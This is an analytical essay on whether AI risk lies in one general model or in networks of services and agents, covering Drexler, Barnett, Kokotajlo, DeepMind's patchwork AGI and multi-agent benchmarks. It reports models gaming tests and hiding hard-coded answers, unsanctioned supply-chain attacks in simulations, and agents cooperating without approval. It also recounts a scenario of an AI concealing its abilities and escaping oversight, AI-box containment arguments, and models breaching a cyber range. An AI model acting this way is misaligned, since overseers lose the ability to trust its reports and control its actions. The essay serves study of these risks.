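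Even if the services route is easier, cheaper and just as useful, Drexler thought developers needed advice to stay on it, because usefulness is not the only motive. People have long dreamed of building an AGI, and he thought they probably would "unless actively prevented". He also thought the services would make an AGI easier to build, and he saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

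He conceded other risks. Advanced services could give criminals and other bad actors more power, and could disrupt employment, privacy and military security without anyone intending harm. Companies could use them to make products that people enjoy but that harm them, such as more addictive games. Connected services might start to behave like an agent even though nobody had designed one, which he thought needed further study. Someone might also deliberately build an agent to make as much money as possible, which he considered a particularly difficult problem. He warned that familiar harms might arrive sooner than people expected because automated research could speed everything up. In his view, the harder questions would be about what people choose to do with AI.

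### The cost of starting from scratch

*Reframing Superintelligence* appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. In it, Drexler wrote that he found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. Four years later, people were using one language model to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

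In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, argued that the services model had left out *foundation models*, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. He had taken Drexler to mean that companies would train a separate model from scratch for each task, using as little computation as the task required. Automation would then spread slowly through the economy, from the tasks that needed the least computation to those that needed the most. Training a separate model for each task might be sensible when training takes little computation, but it is very wasteful when a good model takes ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train.

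Barnett illustrated this with invented numbers. In the example, automating any one task by itself costs $1 trillion, but a company could instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then adapt it to each task for $1 billion. The last column of the table adds a less favourable case, in which the general model costs $500 billion and so does each adaptation.

| Tasks automated | Separate training | Barnett's general model | General model with costly adaptation |
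|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $5.5 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | $50.5 trillion |

The first task costs the same in every column. In Barnett's case, each later task costs a thousandth as much as the first. Companies would automate almost nothing until someone had paid for the general model, and soon afterwards they could afford to automate any task worth more than a billion dollars. He therefore expected one big jump rather than a gradual process lasting decades, although he did not expect a single agent to take over the world.

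He acknowledged that models become more general by degrees, as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, so the jump may not be sudden. He guessed that a model that can automate nearly everything would take between a hundred thousand and ten billion times as much training computation as one that can automate a few valuable tasks, a range that leaves the speed very uncertain. The result also depends on adaptation being cheap. In the last column, where adaptation is expensive, sharing a model saves a little under half the cost of ten tasks, and each task would again have to justify a large expense before it was automated. Box stacking, one of Barnett's examples, may be closer to this case than translation is, since every warehouse needs robots however cheap the software becomes.

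Few companies can pay the fixed cost of a leading foundation model, and Barnett thought that a company using a hundredth of the leader's computation would have practically no customers. Millions of AIs might be at work, as Drexler expected, but most would be modified versions of a handful of base models. A flaw in one base model could pass to the versions built from it throughout the economy. Barnett thought that having so few developers might also make AI easier to control, roughly offsetting this danger.

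He still expected specialised AIs, because a general model costs more per use. A company that sells translation would want to compress its model until it could do little besides translate. A company that wanted an AI chief executive might pay for as much general ability as it could get.

Barnett read Drexler more harshly than the text warranted. In 2019 Drexler had already written that developers would build on earlier components, retrain a network that nearly fitted a new task, and spread the cost of training over any number of copies. Barnett acknowledged that he might be describing an impression Drexler had not intended. Barnett's objection does count against Drexler's belief that broad ability would come from coordinating narrower systems. Drexler had thought it would be surprising if one network design turned out best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating French. A foundation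 model with a thousand adaptations still fits the definition of CAIS because it is a collection of services, but much of the general ability is now in one component.

### Drexler's revisions

Drexler reviewed his report section by section in 2023. He thought its abstract model fitted the facts quite well, even though the technology had developed very differently from what he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models were a general technology that could provide many different services. He took this partly as support for his view, because a general language model turned out to be easy to adapt to a narrow role through further training or instructions.

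He also partly retreated from his 2019 argument that squeezing every ability into one agent would add complexity for no benefit. He saw in language models a way that a single system could have very broad abilities without anyone having to engineer each one, and wrote that this weakened his argument significantly but not decisively. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had assumed, and he expected people to build them even though services had made them less valuable. It worried him that a model able to imitate many human characters could also imitate a hostile one. But the models had acquired their knowledge by predicting text, without pursuing anything in the world, which fitted his claim that intelligence need not come with goals of its own.

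Around this time Drexler began calling his alternative an "open agency". He contrasted it with a unitary agent, whose goals and plans are internal to one system and may be hidden from the people trying to control it. In an open agency, different systems propose plans, criticise them and carry them out, so people can inspect what passes between them.

#### Generality as a job

By June 2025, Drexler had included large general models in his account. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) describes generality as a specialised role. Large models would interpret requests, keep track of the context and assign work, while smaller models would supply detailed knowledge of particular fields.

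His economic case rests on how training costs grow. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of *parameters* (its weights) multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. Good results require the amount of text to grow in step with the number of parameters, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size. A model one-tenth as large costs about one-hundredth as much to train. The budget for one model of 500 billion parameters would therefore pay for 100 models of 50 billion, with ten times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models of 5 billion, with a hundred times as many. Each small model would also be cheaper to run.

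This calculation covers only computing costs, as Drexler acknowledged. To create a good cardiology model, someone has to choose the data and judge the answers, and the people qualified to do this are in hospitals, not AI companies. Someone also has to coordinate the specialist models. He thought the need for this work explained why companies had kept building large general models, since money was easier to find than experts' time, and he expected AI to reduce that need. The calculation also counts every parameter as new knowledge, but a hundred specialist models would all have to learn English and a good deal of common sense, so much of the extra capacity would be duplicated.

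One of his examples was Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni can do far more than any of its parts, but it is weaker evidence for an economy of specialised AIs, because many of those parts are ordinary software and databases, and the language model that directs them is a general one.

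Drexler thought this raised new problems for governments. A model that was good at coordinating others could direct enormous resources with few abilities of its own, so testing it alone would reveal little. Limits on the computation that companies may use for training would also be less effective if many small models could do the work of a large one.

#### Intelligence as a resource

He continued to expect AI to speed up its own development without any self-improving machine. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he wrote that this process was in its early stages, and he compared it with an older advance. Researchers once had to work out by hand the formulas for adjusting a neural network's weights, and repeat the work for each new kind of network. Software then took over that work without any program having to rewrite itself, and far more people could experiment with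 neural networks.

Around the start of 2026, Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* summed up two years of his essays. Its main claim is that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity". Drexler compares using advanced AI to how institutions carry out large projects. Planners propose alternatives, decision-makers choose between them, separate teams carry out limited tasks within a budget, and others watch for problems. For example, no one person understood everything about the spacecraft that reached the Moon, and no one agent controlled the whole effort. In his account, AI could fill many of these roles, with people choosing between the plans.

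He accepted the classic argument that a system with unbounded goals would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off, but he denied that a system needs such goals to be highly capable. He also allowed that someone might build a unified agent, and that models might deceive their developers or exploit flaws in how they measure success. He regarded these as problems for engineering and governance, not as inevitable results of high ability.

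In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic credited Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of improving services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Clark described leaving several research agents to read thousands of papers while he went for a hike. Drexler deserves this credit for predicting how people use AI, but it is less clear that he was right about where the ability comes from, because several agents doing different jobs may all be instances of one general model.

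Drexler wrote in the same essay that compound systems with many components had become dominant. That can be true even if one general model does most of the reasoning in each system, but such a model changes the basis of his safety argument. In 2019, the argument relied partly on no component having the full range of abilities. Once a single component has very broad abilities, the argument has to rely on how people arrange the components and limit what each may do, and someone in a hurry can leave those limits out.

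### General ability that nobody designed

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind developed a related idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). They argue that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this *patchwork AGI*.

One example is a financial report produced by four agents. The first takes the request and divides up the work. The second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and the fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results. In the example, none of the four could have produced the report alone. Their abilities differ because they have different tools and scaffolds, and a scaffold that makes an agent better at one kind of work can make it worse at others.

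The economic argument is that a leading general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if leading models become much cheaper, specialised ones may still cost slightly less. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect demand to support a great many specialised agents, along with software that sends each task to a suitable one. On this view, an AGI would be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents.

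Many agents would exist because they are cheap, but that does not mean a network of them would reach general ability before a single model does. A company can buy cheap agents for routine work while a laboratory elsewhere trains a model that can do nearly everything, just as people built supercomputers even though calculators were cheap.

#### Shared protocols

Agents cannot combine their skills unless they can communicate, so Tomašev and colleagues give a large role to shared *protocols*, which are agreed formats for exchanging messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, introduced in 2024, gives AI systems a standard way to connect to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a standard way to pass work to one another.

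A shared standard reduces the number of software connectors that programmers have to write. If 100 agents need to use the same 100 tools and every pair needs its own connector, programmers have to write 10,000. If everyone follows one standard, each agent and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 200. A new tool that follows the standard is then available to every agent at once. The DeepMind researchers think that the spread of such standards may matter as much for general ability as improvements in the agents themselves.

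The cost of installing and connecting agents also affects when general ability arrives. New technologies often lower measured productivity at first, while firms spend money on reorganising, and raise it later. If agents remain expensive to install and connect, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come late. If those costs fall close to zero, the network could grow faster than the safeguards around it. A better coordinating program could also cause a sudden change by getting more out of agents already in use.

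In either case people might not notice at first, because a patchwork is never released as a whole and so has no pre-release test like the one a developer can give a single model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems beyond any of their members, across a wide range of subjects, and for clusters of agents that settle into constant close contact. They would still count a network as a patchwork if it hired people for narrow tasks, as long as the agents set the objectives. One remedy they propose is to confine a whole market of agents, rather than a single AI, with checked connections to the outside and human approval for actions that affect the real world.

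#### How the patchwork differs from Drexler's services

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a forerunner and say their own contribution is to work out the consequences for safety. But in Drexler's model, general ability comes from an organised development process, in which people and programs respond to a request by building and testing a new service. The patchwork forms when agents from different owners trade and cooperate, perhaps without a central coordinator and without anyone intending the result. Drexler offered services as an alternative to a powerful agent, while the DeepMind researchers think a network might become one, as a corporation can pursue aims that none of its employees holds. Their main subject is the risk of such an accidental agent, which Drexler had listed among the risks that needed more study.

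They also accept that the agents may all be copies of one base model, which they think would help the agents coordinate and reduce conflicts between their aims. This is close to Barnett's common ancestry. If it happens, the agents would differ mostly in their tools and instructions, and "patchwork" would describe how they are arranged better than where their ability comes from.

The hypothesis also depends on each agent falling well short of general ability. As evidence, Tomašev and colleagues point out that models still made trivial mistakes, and that most could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. But by late 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The more a single agent can do, the less a network adds, and the more likely it is that one model will reach general ability first.

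## The view that one capable system is still the danger to plan for

Yudkowsky, Soares and others who worry about a single powerful AI don't deny that it will come with tools, customers and a good deal of ordinary software. They think these surroundings matter less than the model inside them. None of them puts the case in quite this form, but it comes to five steps:

1. A few models have most of the general skill.
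2. All instances of a model share its weights.
3. Training gives a model dispositions, and these go with the weights into every product.
4. Customers give the model tools and long tasks.
5. So the unit of risk is the model with all its copies, whatever software surrounds each of them.

### Observations and conjectures

General skill is in fact concentrated in a few models, for the reasons of cost that Barnett gave. More specialised skills tend to arrive with it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) increasingly sees skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming, not of training for attacks. But other models soon reach the level of the leading ones. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In 2025 AISI found these "open-weight" models six to ten months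 behind the best ones at cyber tasks, and it has since measured a smaller gap.

Instances of the same version do share weights, but a product family may also include smaller or specially trained versions, each with its own weights.

There is some evidence, though limited, that a model keeps its dispositions when it is built into products. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the 2025 online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Anthropic noticed in its own evaluations that the model sometimes cheated on the tests used to check its code, either by writing code that merely returned the expected values or by changing the tests to match its code. Users saw the same behavior in their own projects, and one complained that the model had started hiding the hard-coded answers in different files. Neither Anthropic nor its customers wanted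 this. Yudkowsky and Soares think training produced it by rewarding any cheating that went undetected.

In September 2026 AISI also reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That a tendency to overstep can vary between models suggests that it comes at least partly from training, so developers may be able to train it away.

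It is a conjecture that training will produce lasting goals that nobody intended and that persist whatever instructions a model receives. Soares argued for part of this in 2023, claiming that an AI's ability to complete long tasks and its tendency to behave as though it wants things are "more-or-less the same fact". He reasoned that long projects keep going wrong, so whoever finishes one has to keep returning to the target and finding ways around obstacles. He added that the target need not be the one the developers trained for, and that a person trying to switch the AI off would be another obstacle.

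Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that Soares was using "want" in two senses. In the first, an AI finds good ways to get whatever someone asks for, so people can control what it pursues by changing the request. The usual arguments about danger depend on the second, in which an AI has aims that people cannot control or test. Users still direct today's models mainly by writing instructions, even on long tasks, which fits Christiano's account. The cheating on tests fits Soares's claim that an AI may aim at something slightly different from what people asked for, but it is much narrower than a goal that lasts across thousands of unrelated jobs.

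People on both sides of this debate agree that customers give models tools and long tasks. AI companies build agents because users and investors want them, much as Gwern predicted on economic grounds. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and they note similar enthusiasm at Microsoft, Google and xAI.

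These facts alone don't establish the conclusion. Copies can be dangerous together because they share a flaw. Suppose three reviewers each miss one dangerous change in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss about one in a thousand. If they are instances of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss one in ten. This can happen without the copies having any goals. The claim that they would work together towards an aim of their own is much bigger, and it depends on the conjecture about lasting goals. Both claims also assume that the surrounding software will not reliably catch the problem.

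### The sealed AI as a concession

An older argument about the box addresses that last assumption. The argument is that if people could not safely hold a superior AI under the strictest isolation, they will do no better with looser arrangements. On this reading, proponents assumed a sealed AI as a concession to sceptics, to argue that even the best imaginable containment would fail. This fits how Yudkowsky behaved in 2002, when he mostly agreed that nobody would build the box but kept arguing about whether it would work.

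The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue first that developers won't keep an AI in a box, and then that a box wouldn't work if they did. They point out that owners could easily stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never going near them. That AI would be safe but useless, and companies are building AI to cure cancer and invent new technology.

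Suppose the AI is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, who hopes to get a new technology from it. She will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, because the point is to build something no human could have designed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Alice then serves as the AI's arms and legs. Their argument does not require the AI to manipulate her. She might stay entirely loyal to her employer and still build something harmful by following the AI's instructions. People often read the argument as a claim that a clever enough AI could manipulate any gatekeeper, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is probably true but do not rely on.

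The inference from the strict arrangement to the looser one is valid in its simplest form. If the AI can cause a catastrophe by talking to Alice, it can still do so after someone also gives it an email account. This holds as long as the AI is the same, the new arrangement permits everything the old one did, and nobody has added a defence.

Real arrangements often add defences. A company that connects an AI to its computers may also record every command and have another program look for suspicious ones. Another laboratory might take Alice's machine apart before anyone switches it on. An arrangement can give the AI more access but check more strictly what happens next, and then the inference fails. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the strictest arrangement would have the box and all of these checks. The inference would then hold, but they would have to defend the much harder premise that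 an AI could get past the box and the checks combined, which the AI-box games did not test.

The premise also concerns an AI whose inventions people cannot verify. Some valuable results are easier to check than to find. For example, a simple program can confirm each step of a mathematical proof, even if no human could have thought of it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger argument about a new machine or drug, which is hard to verify in the same way as the cancer protein in Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky. Their claim that an AI is no longer safe once it can affect the world is too strong when the effect is small and easy to check.

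Isolation could make a large difference for a less capable AI. It might be unable to get anything harmful past Alice but still do a lot of damage with an internet connection. The argument about the box doesn't cover that case. If anything, it adds to the reasons to worry about connected AI, since an AI would need less skill to cause harm with a connection than without one.

### Are a million copies one AI?

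Barnett criticised Drexler in 2023 but credited him with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, thought this was backwards. He wrote that nobody had ever denied that an AI would copy itself, and that in the stories about a single AI taking over, the copies coordinate so well that it makes more sense to call them one agent than a society. He thought GPT-4 was already closer to being a single agent than readers who trusted Drexler's 2019 report would have expected.

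Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was more general than Drexler had led people to expect, but not that it was more unified. He expected that if a later GPT took over the world, it would do so as a coalition of millions of copies. Kokotajlo proposed four tests of unity and thought GPT-4 passed them all: the copies have the same values, they have the same memories, they have no factions, and the system has no separate modules.

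Barnett answered that a copy's values can vary with its prompt, the instructions it receives. Kokotajlo accepted this but expected the weights to determine more of a copy's values over time, partly because companies were deliberately training them in. The evidence since then supports both. AISI can measure differences in how often models overstep, so something in the weights carries over from one run to the next, but a customer's instructions still determine most of what an instance does. Kokotajlo later told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each run one to three of their smartest AIs in a million copies, roughly ten minds could end up deciding almost everything. He was counting a million copies as one mind, which Barnett disputed.

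Barnett conceded the test about memory, since every copy of GPT-4 had learned the same things in training and got the same upgrades from OpenAI. Memory is less uniform in the products people use now. Assistants often keep notes about each user, and agents keep working files during a long job, so two instances with the same weights may have quite different information about what is going on. But these records don't always stay separate. Another participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that isolating instances does little good if they can browse the web and read what other instances have left there.

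Factions were harder to judge, because hardly anyone had yet put many copies of GPT-4 to work together. Barnett called the claim speculative for that reason. Kokotajlo agreed that there had been little to observe, but he asked what would set the copies against each other and doubted that different prompts would be enough. One participant in the same discussion had found that GPT-4 could spot its own rule-breaking output if he showed it to a new session without the prompt that caused it. This is a small piece of evidence against Kokotajlo, since it suggests that one copy can check another when someone assigns it to. Large groups of agents now exist, and they can also cooperate in ways their owners never approved, as hundreds of OpenAI agents did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

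Kokotajlo's strongest point was that the field could have developed in the modular way Drexler described but had instead produced three big labs with three big models. Barnett granted that GPT-4 wasn't modular and that this counted against Drexler. He added that a general model can still have a narrow job, just as companies divide work among human assistants who are each capable of many things. Kokotajlo said a world with millions of modified versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would be somewhat like Drexler's, but he saw no sign of it coming. He had noticed something like it only among smaller models such as Llama, which Meta had released for others to modify. As open-weight models get closer to the leading models, that exception covers more capable systems than it did in 2023.

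Much of the disagreement was about what "unified" means. Barnett compared the copies with a brain, whose billions of neurons produce one stream of behaviour, and by that standard GPT-4 was nowhere near unified. Kokotajlo thought Barnett had retreated to an easier claim, and that it was enough for the copies to be alike and have no reason to fight. Because the copies are alike, a flaw in one is likely to be in the others, which supports the more modest worry about one model with many copies. For a takeover, the copies would also have to find each other, agree on a plan and avoid being noticed, which their similarity makes easier but does not guarantee.

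### The 2017 scenario

During the exchange, Kokotajlo quoted a 2017 Facebook comment by Yudkowsky that he thought looked more prophetic than Drexler's account of AI services. The comment describes a scenario that begins with somebody trying to teach a research AI to obey human orders safely. The AI consists of neural networks that act on a picture of the world built by other networks, and some of its parts modify themselves. The company's staff find its preferences hard to interpret. Some of them are working on a safer but much less powerful version.

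There are many false alarms. The staff also catch and patch real misbehaviour, but the patches miss strategies that arise in parts of the system the staff cannot see into. The AI learns what earns approval and what its makers don't want to hear, and they eventually mistake this for an understanding of what they want. They shut down six visible attempts to develop hidden reasoning, but a seventh succeeds. When someone suggests slowing down, someone else points out that China and Russia have both stolen the code from six months earlier, and that Russia probably won't be careful. The AI starts to conceal how capable it has become, builds a helper outside the company's view, and finally remakes the universe to suit a goal that nobody chose.

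In this story, a company team patches a complicated product under competitive pressure, with poor security and colleagues who disagree about the risk. There is no sealed box or lone gatekeeper at a terminal. So at least one leading holder of the view had pictured something like ordinary software development well before ChatGPT. He kept the ending of the older picture, in which all the parts end up serving a single goal.

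Barnett was unimpressed. He said people already knew in 2017 that neural networks were hard to interpret, and he thought AI would improve mainly by assisting researchers, not by rewriting parts of itself during training. He knew of no significant evidence that a plotting agent forms inside a model during real training runs. He also expected training to favour models that do impressive things, so a model would be unlikely to hide its abilities.

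Barnett's guess about self-improvement has held up better than Yudkowsky's. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions two OpenAI researchers who boasted in July 2025 of using their latest agent to train a better version of itself. That example involves a research team using an AI, though one of the researchers described the aim as automating their own job. Barnett's confidence about concealment looks less justified than it did, because users reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hid shortcuts from them. That is still a much smaller deception than hiding an ability from a whole company through months of training.

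### What one model can do with tools

The argument also requires a single model to be capable enough to matter. AISI tests one kind of capability with *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that an AI tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, which it did in three of ten attempts. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range.

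Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find. Each model had the goal of taking administrative control of the research part of the network, and worked without human help.

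| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can earn that rating by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

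Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several test conditions that favoured the attacking models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network, although it ran automatic protection software. One standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login credentials.

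The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, a better scaffold or a human guide might improve the results. That seems right about the models' skill, but twelve wins out of twelve is not a minimum success rate against real companies, which may have people watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the NCSC was more careful. He said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

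GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, failed every time on the same range, while the newer models succeeded in every completed run, so the difference probably lay mostly in the models themselves. AISI told the models to attack, so the test doesn't show whether they would do so without being told. It also couldn't show how much a good security team would have helped.

The safeguards AISI switched off are part of what is supposed to make such a model safe to sell, but they protect the public only while the developer runs the model or controls who does. Haigh said open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months, and he expected models with Astra's cyber skills to be available for download during 2027. Anyone who downloads one will choose the software that runs around it, including any safeguards.

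## One general model or many components

Drexler and his critics could both cite as evidence a coding assistant that starts twenty helpers, each with its own instructions and files but all running on the same weights. Whether that is one AI or twenty depends on whether we are counting sets of weights or running helpers.

### Where a system can be divided

| Level | What would make it modular | Usual practice by late 2026 |
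|---|---|---|
| Inside the network | Different parts handle different inputs | Many networks use only some of their weights at a time, but developers train all of them together |
| One model and its scaffold | Ordinary software supplies tools, memory and checks | Nearly all agents work this way |
| Several instances of one model | One instance gives work to others | An option in the main coding products |
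| Several different models | Different weights do different jobs | Often a strong model directing cheaper ones |
| A market of firms | Agents with different owners trade work | The level at which a patchwork AGI would form |

Some of the earlier disagreements mixed these levels. Drexler's remark that compound systems had become dominant is about models and their scaffolds, while Kokotajlo's claim that GPT-4 had no separate modules is about the network, so both can be true.

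A design called a *mixture of experts* makes the first level easy to misread. A small router inside the network sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, which saves computation. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion at a time. Despite the name, nobody assigns one sub-network to law and another to chemistry. Training adjusts the router and the sub-networks together.

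### From request to result

Anthropic's Research feature answers questions by searching the web and a user's own files. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains what happens after someone types a question:

1. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it to memory. It needs the saved copy because its *context window*, the text a model can take into account at once, is limited to 200,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words).
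2. The lead agent starts several helpers, called *subagents*. It tells each one what to find out, which tools and sources to use, where its job stops and how to present the answer.
3. The subagents search at the same time, each with its own context window, and judge what they have found before searching again.
4. They report to the lead agent, which combines the findings and may send out more subagents.
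5. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources, and the user receives the result.

The lead agent decides how to divide the question, and it can do this badly. When an early version told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage and gave no further instructions, one investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question.

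Coding products have a similar structure. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex delegates work. The main agent starts a subagent with a message describing its job, and the subagent works on the same files, keeps its own conversation and reports back when it finishes. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents delegate, describes a similar arrangement in Claude Code and Cursor, and adds that each subagent may use only a short list of approved tools.

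A subagent that handles the database is therefore usually a general model with instructions to handle the database. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes agents that operate virtual computers, where the subagents differ only in the manager's instructions and in the state of the machine they start from. Drexler expected engineers to develop and test a service before anyone used it, but here a general model decides how to divide the work during the job. In one project that translated a branch of physics into machine-checkable mathematics, the main agent gave three to five subagents separate files, merged their work and checked that the whole still compiled. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that nobody had told it to work this way.

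The checks are mostly ordinary software, and they help only if the main agent leaves time for them. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding agent Kimi Code tried to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing genetic sequences, in 40 minutes. The main agent spent 17.5 minutes studying the original and writing the shared code, then gave 22 commands to 20 subagents. It waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Only two subagents had reported back when the 40 minutes ran out. The main agent never tested the combined program, one of the central commands was missing, and the result passed 92 of 440 tests.

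### More agents or more computation?

Anthropic reported that a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2 percent better on its internal research test than Opus 4 alone. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

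But the company also found that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. So the multi-agent systems may have done better largely because they used more tokens. Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel.

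Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations. They gave single agents extra rounds of work to compensate for the teams' parallel work, but the teams still used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, by the paper's measure of overhead.

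| Task | Single agent's average score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Searching for information | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

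Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average effect was close to zero. In the financial tasks, one agent could read news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, put six blocks in a grid and craft a wall. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and it used its limited computation on messages.

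Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. Their results fit this rule only loosely. In office work, the best team improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9 percent, but it barely helped with command-line tasks, where the single agent scored 34.4 percent. Whether the parts of a task can be done separately seems a better guide to whether a team will help.

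The 45 percent rule did worse in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, shop and telecom customers. In the team of AI agents, one talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. Across the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic validity checks, the team did worse than a single agent 12 times and tied once. It did worse even in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. The design was partly at fault, because the agent that planned the work never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this team than against teams in general, but this kind of mistake can happen only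 when different agents plan and act.

#### The cost of passing a message

There is a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write *Y* for the correct answer, *C* for everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* for the messages that agents in a team pass on. If the messages are derived from *C*, then

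*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out a detail that the answer needs, but it can't contain more about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that uses its context perfectly should therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the messages.

Real models don't use long contexts perfectly, so a good summary may help them. The inequality also applies only if the team starts with the same information as the single agent. Subagents that search different websites bring in material the single agent never saw, so the argument has little bearing on Anthropic's question about board members. It fits questions that require several steps of reasoning from known facts. On these, Tran and Kiela found that one agent matched or beat the teams at every budget of reasoning tokens except the smallest, which was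 too small for useful reasoning.

How well a team of agents performs also depends on who designs it. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested teams designed by a program. These teams consistently did worse than asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, though they cost up to ten times as much. Teams designed by experts did better than the program's and were more cost-effective.

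### Writing a whole program

People divide large software projects among teams. Lyu and colleagues tested whether this helps AI agents by asking them to build complete programs, with and without permission to use subagents, and scoring the programs on tests the agents couldn't see. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about one to five percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. The gain was also smaller than the average difference between two runs of the same setup on one task, which was about seven points.

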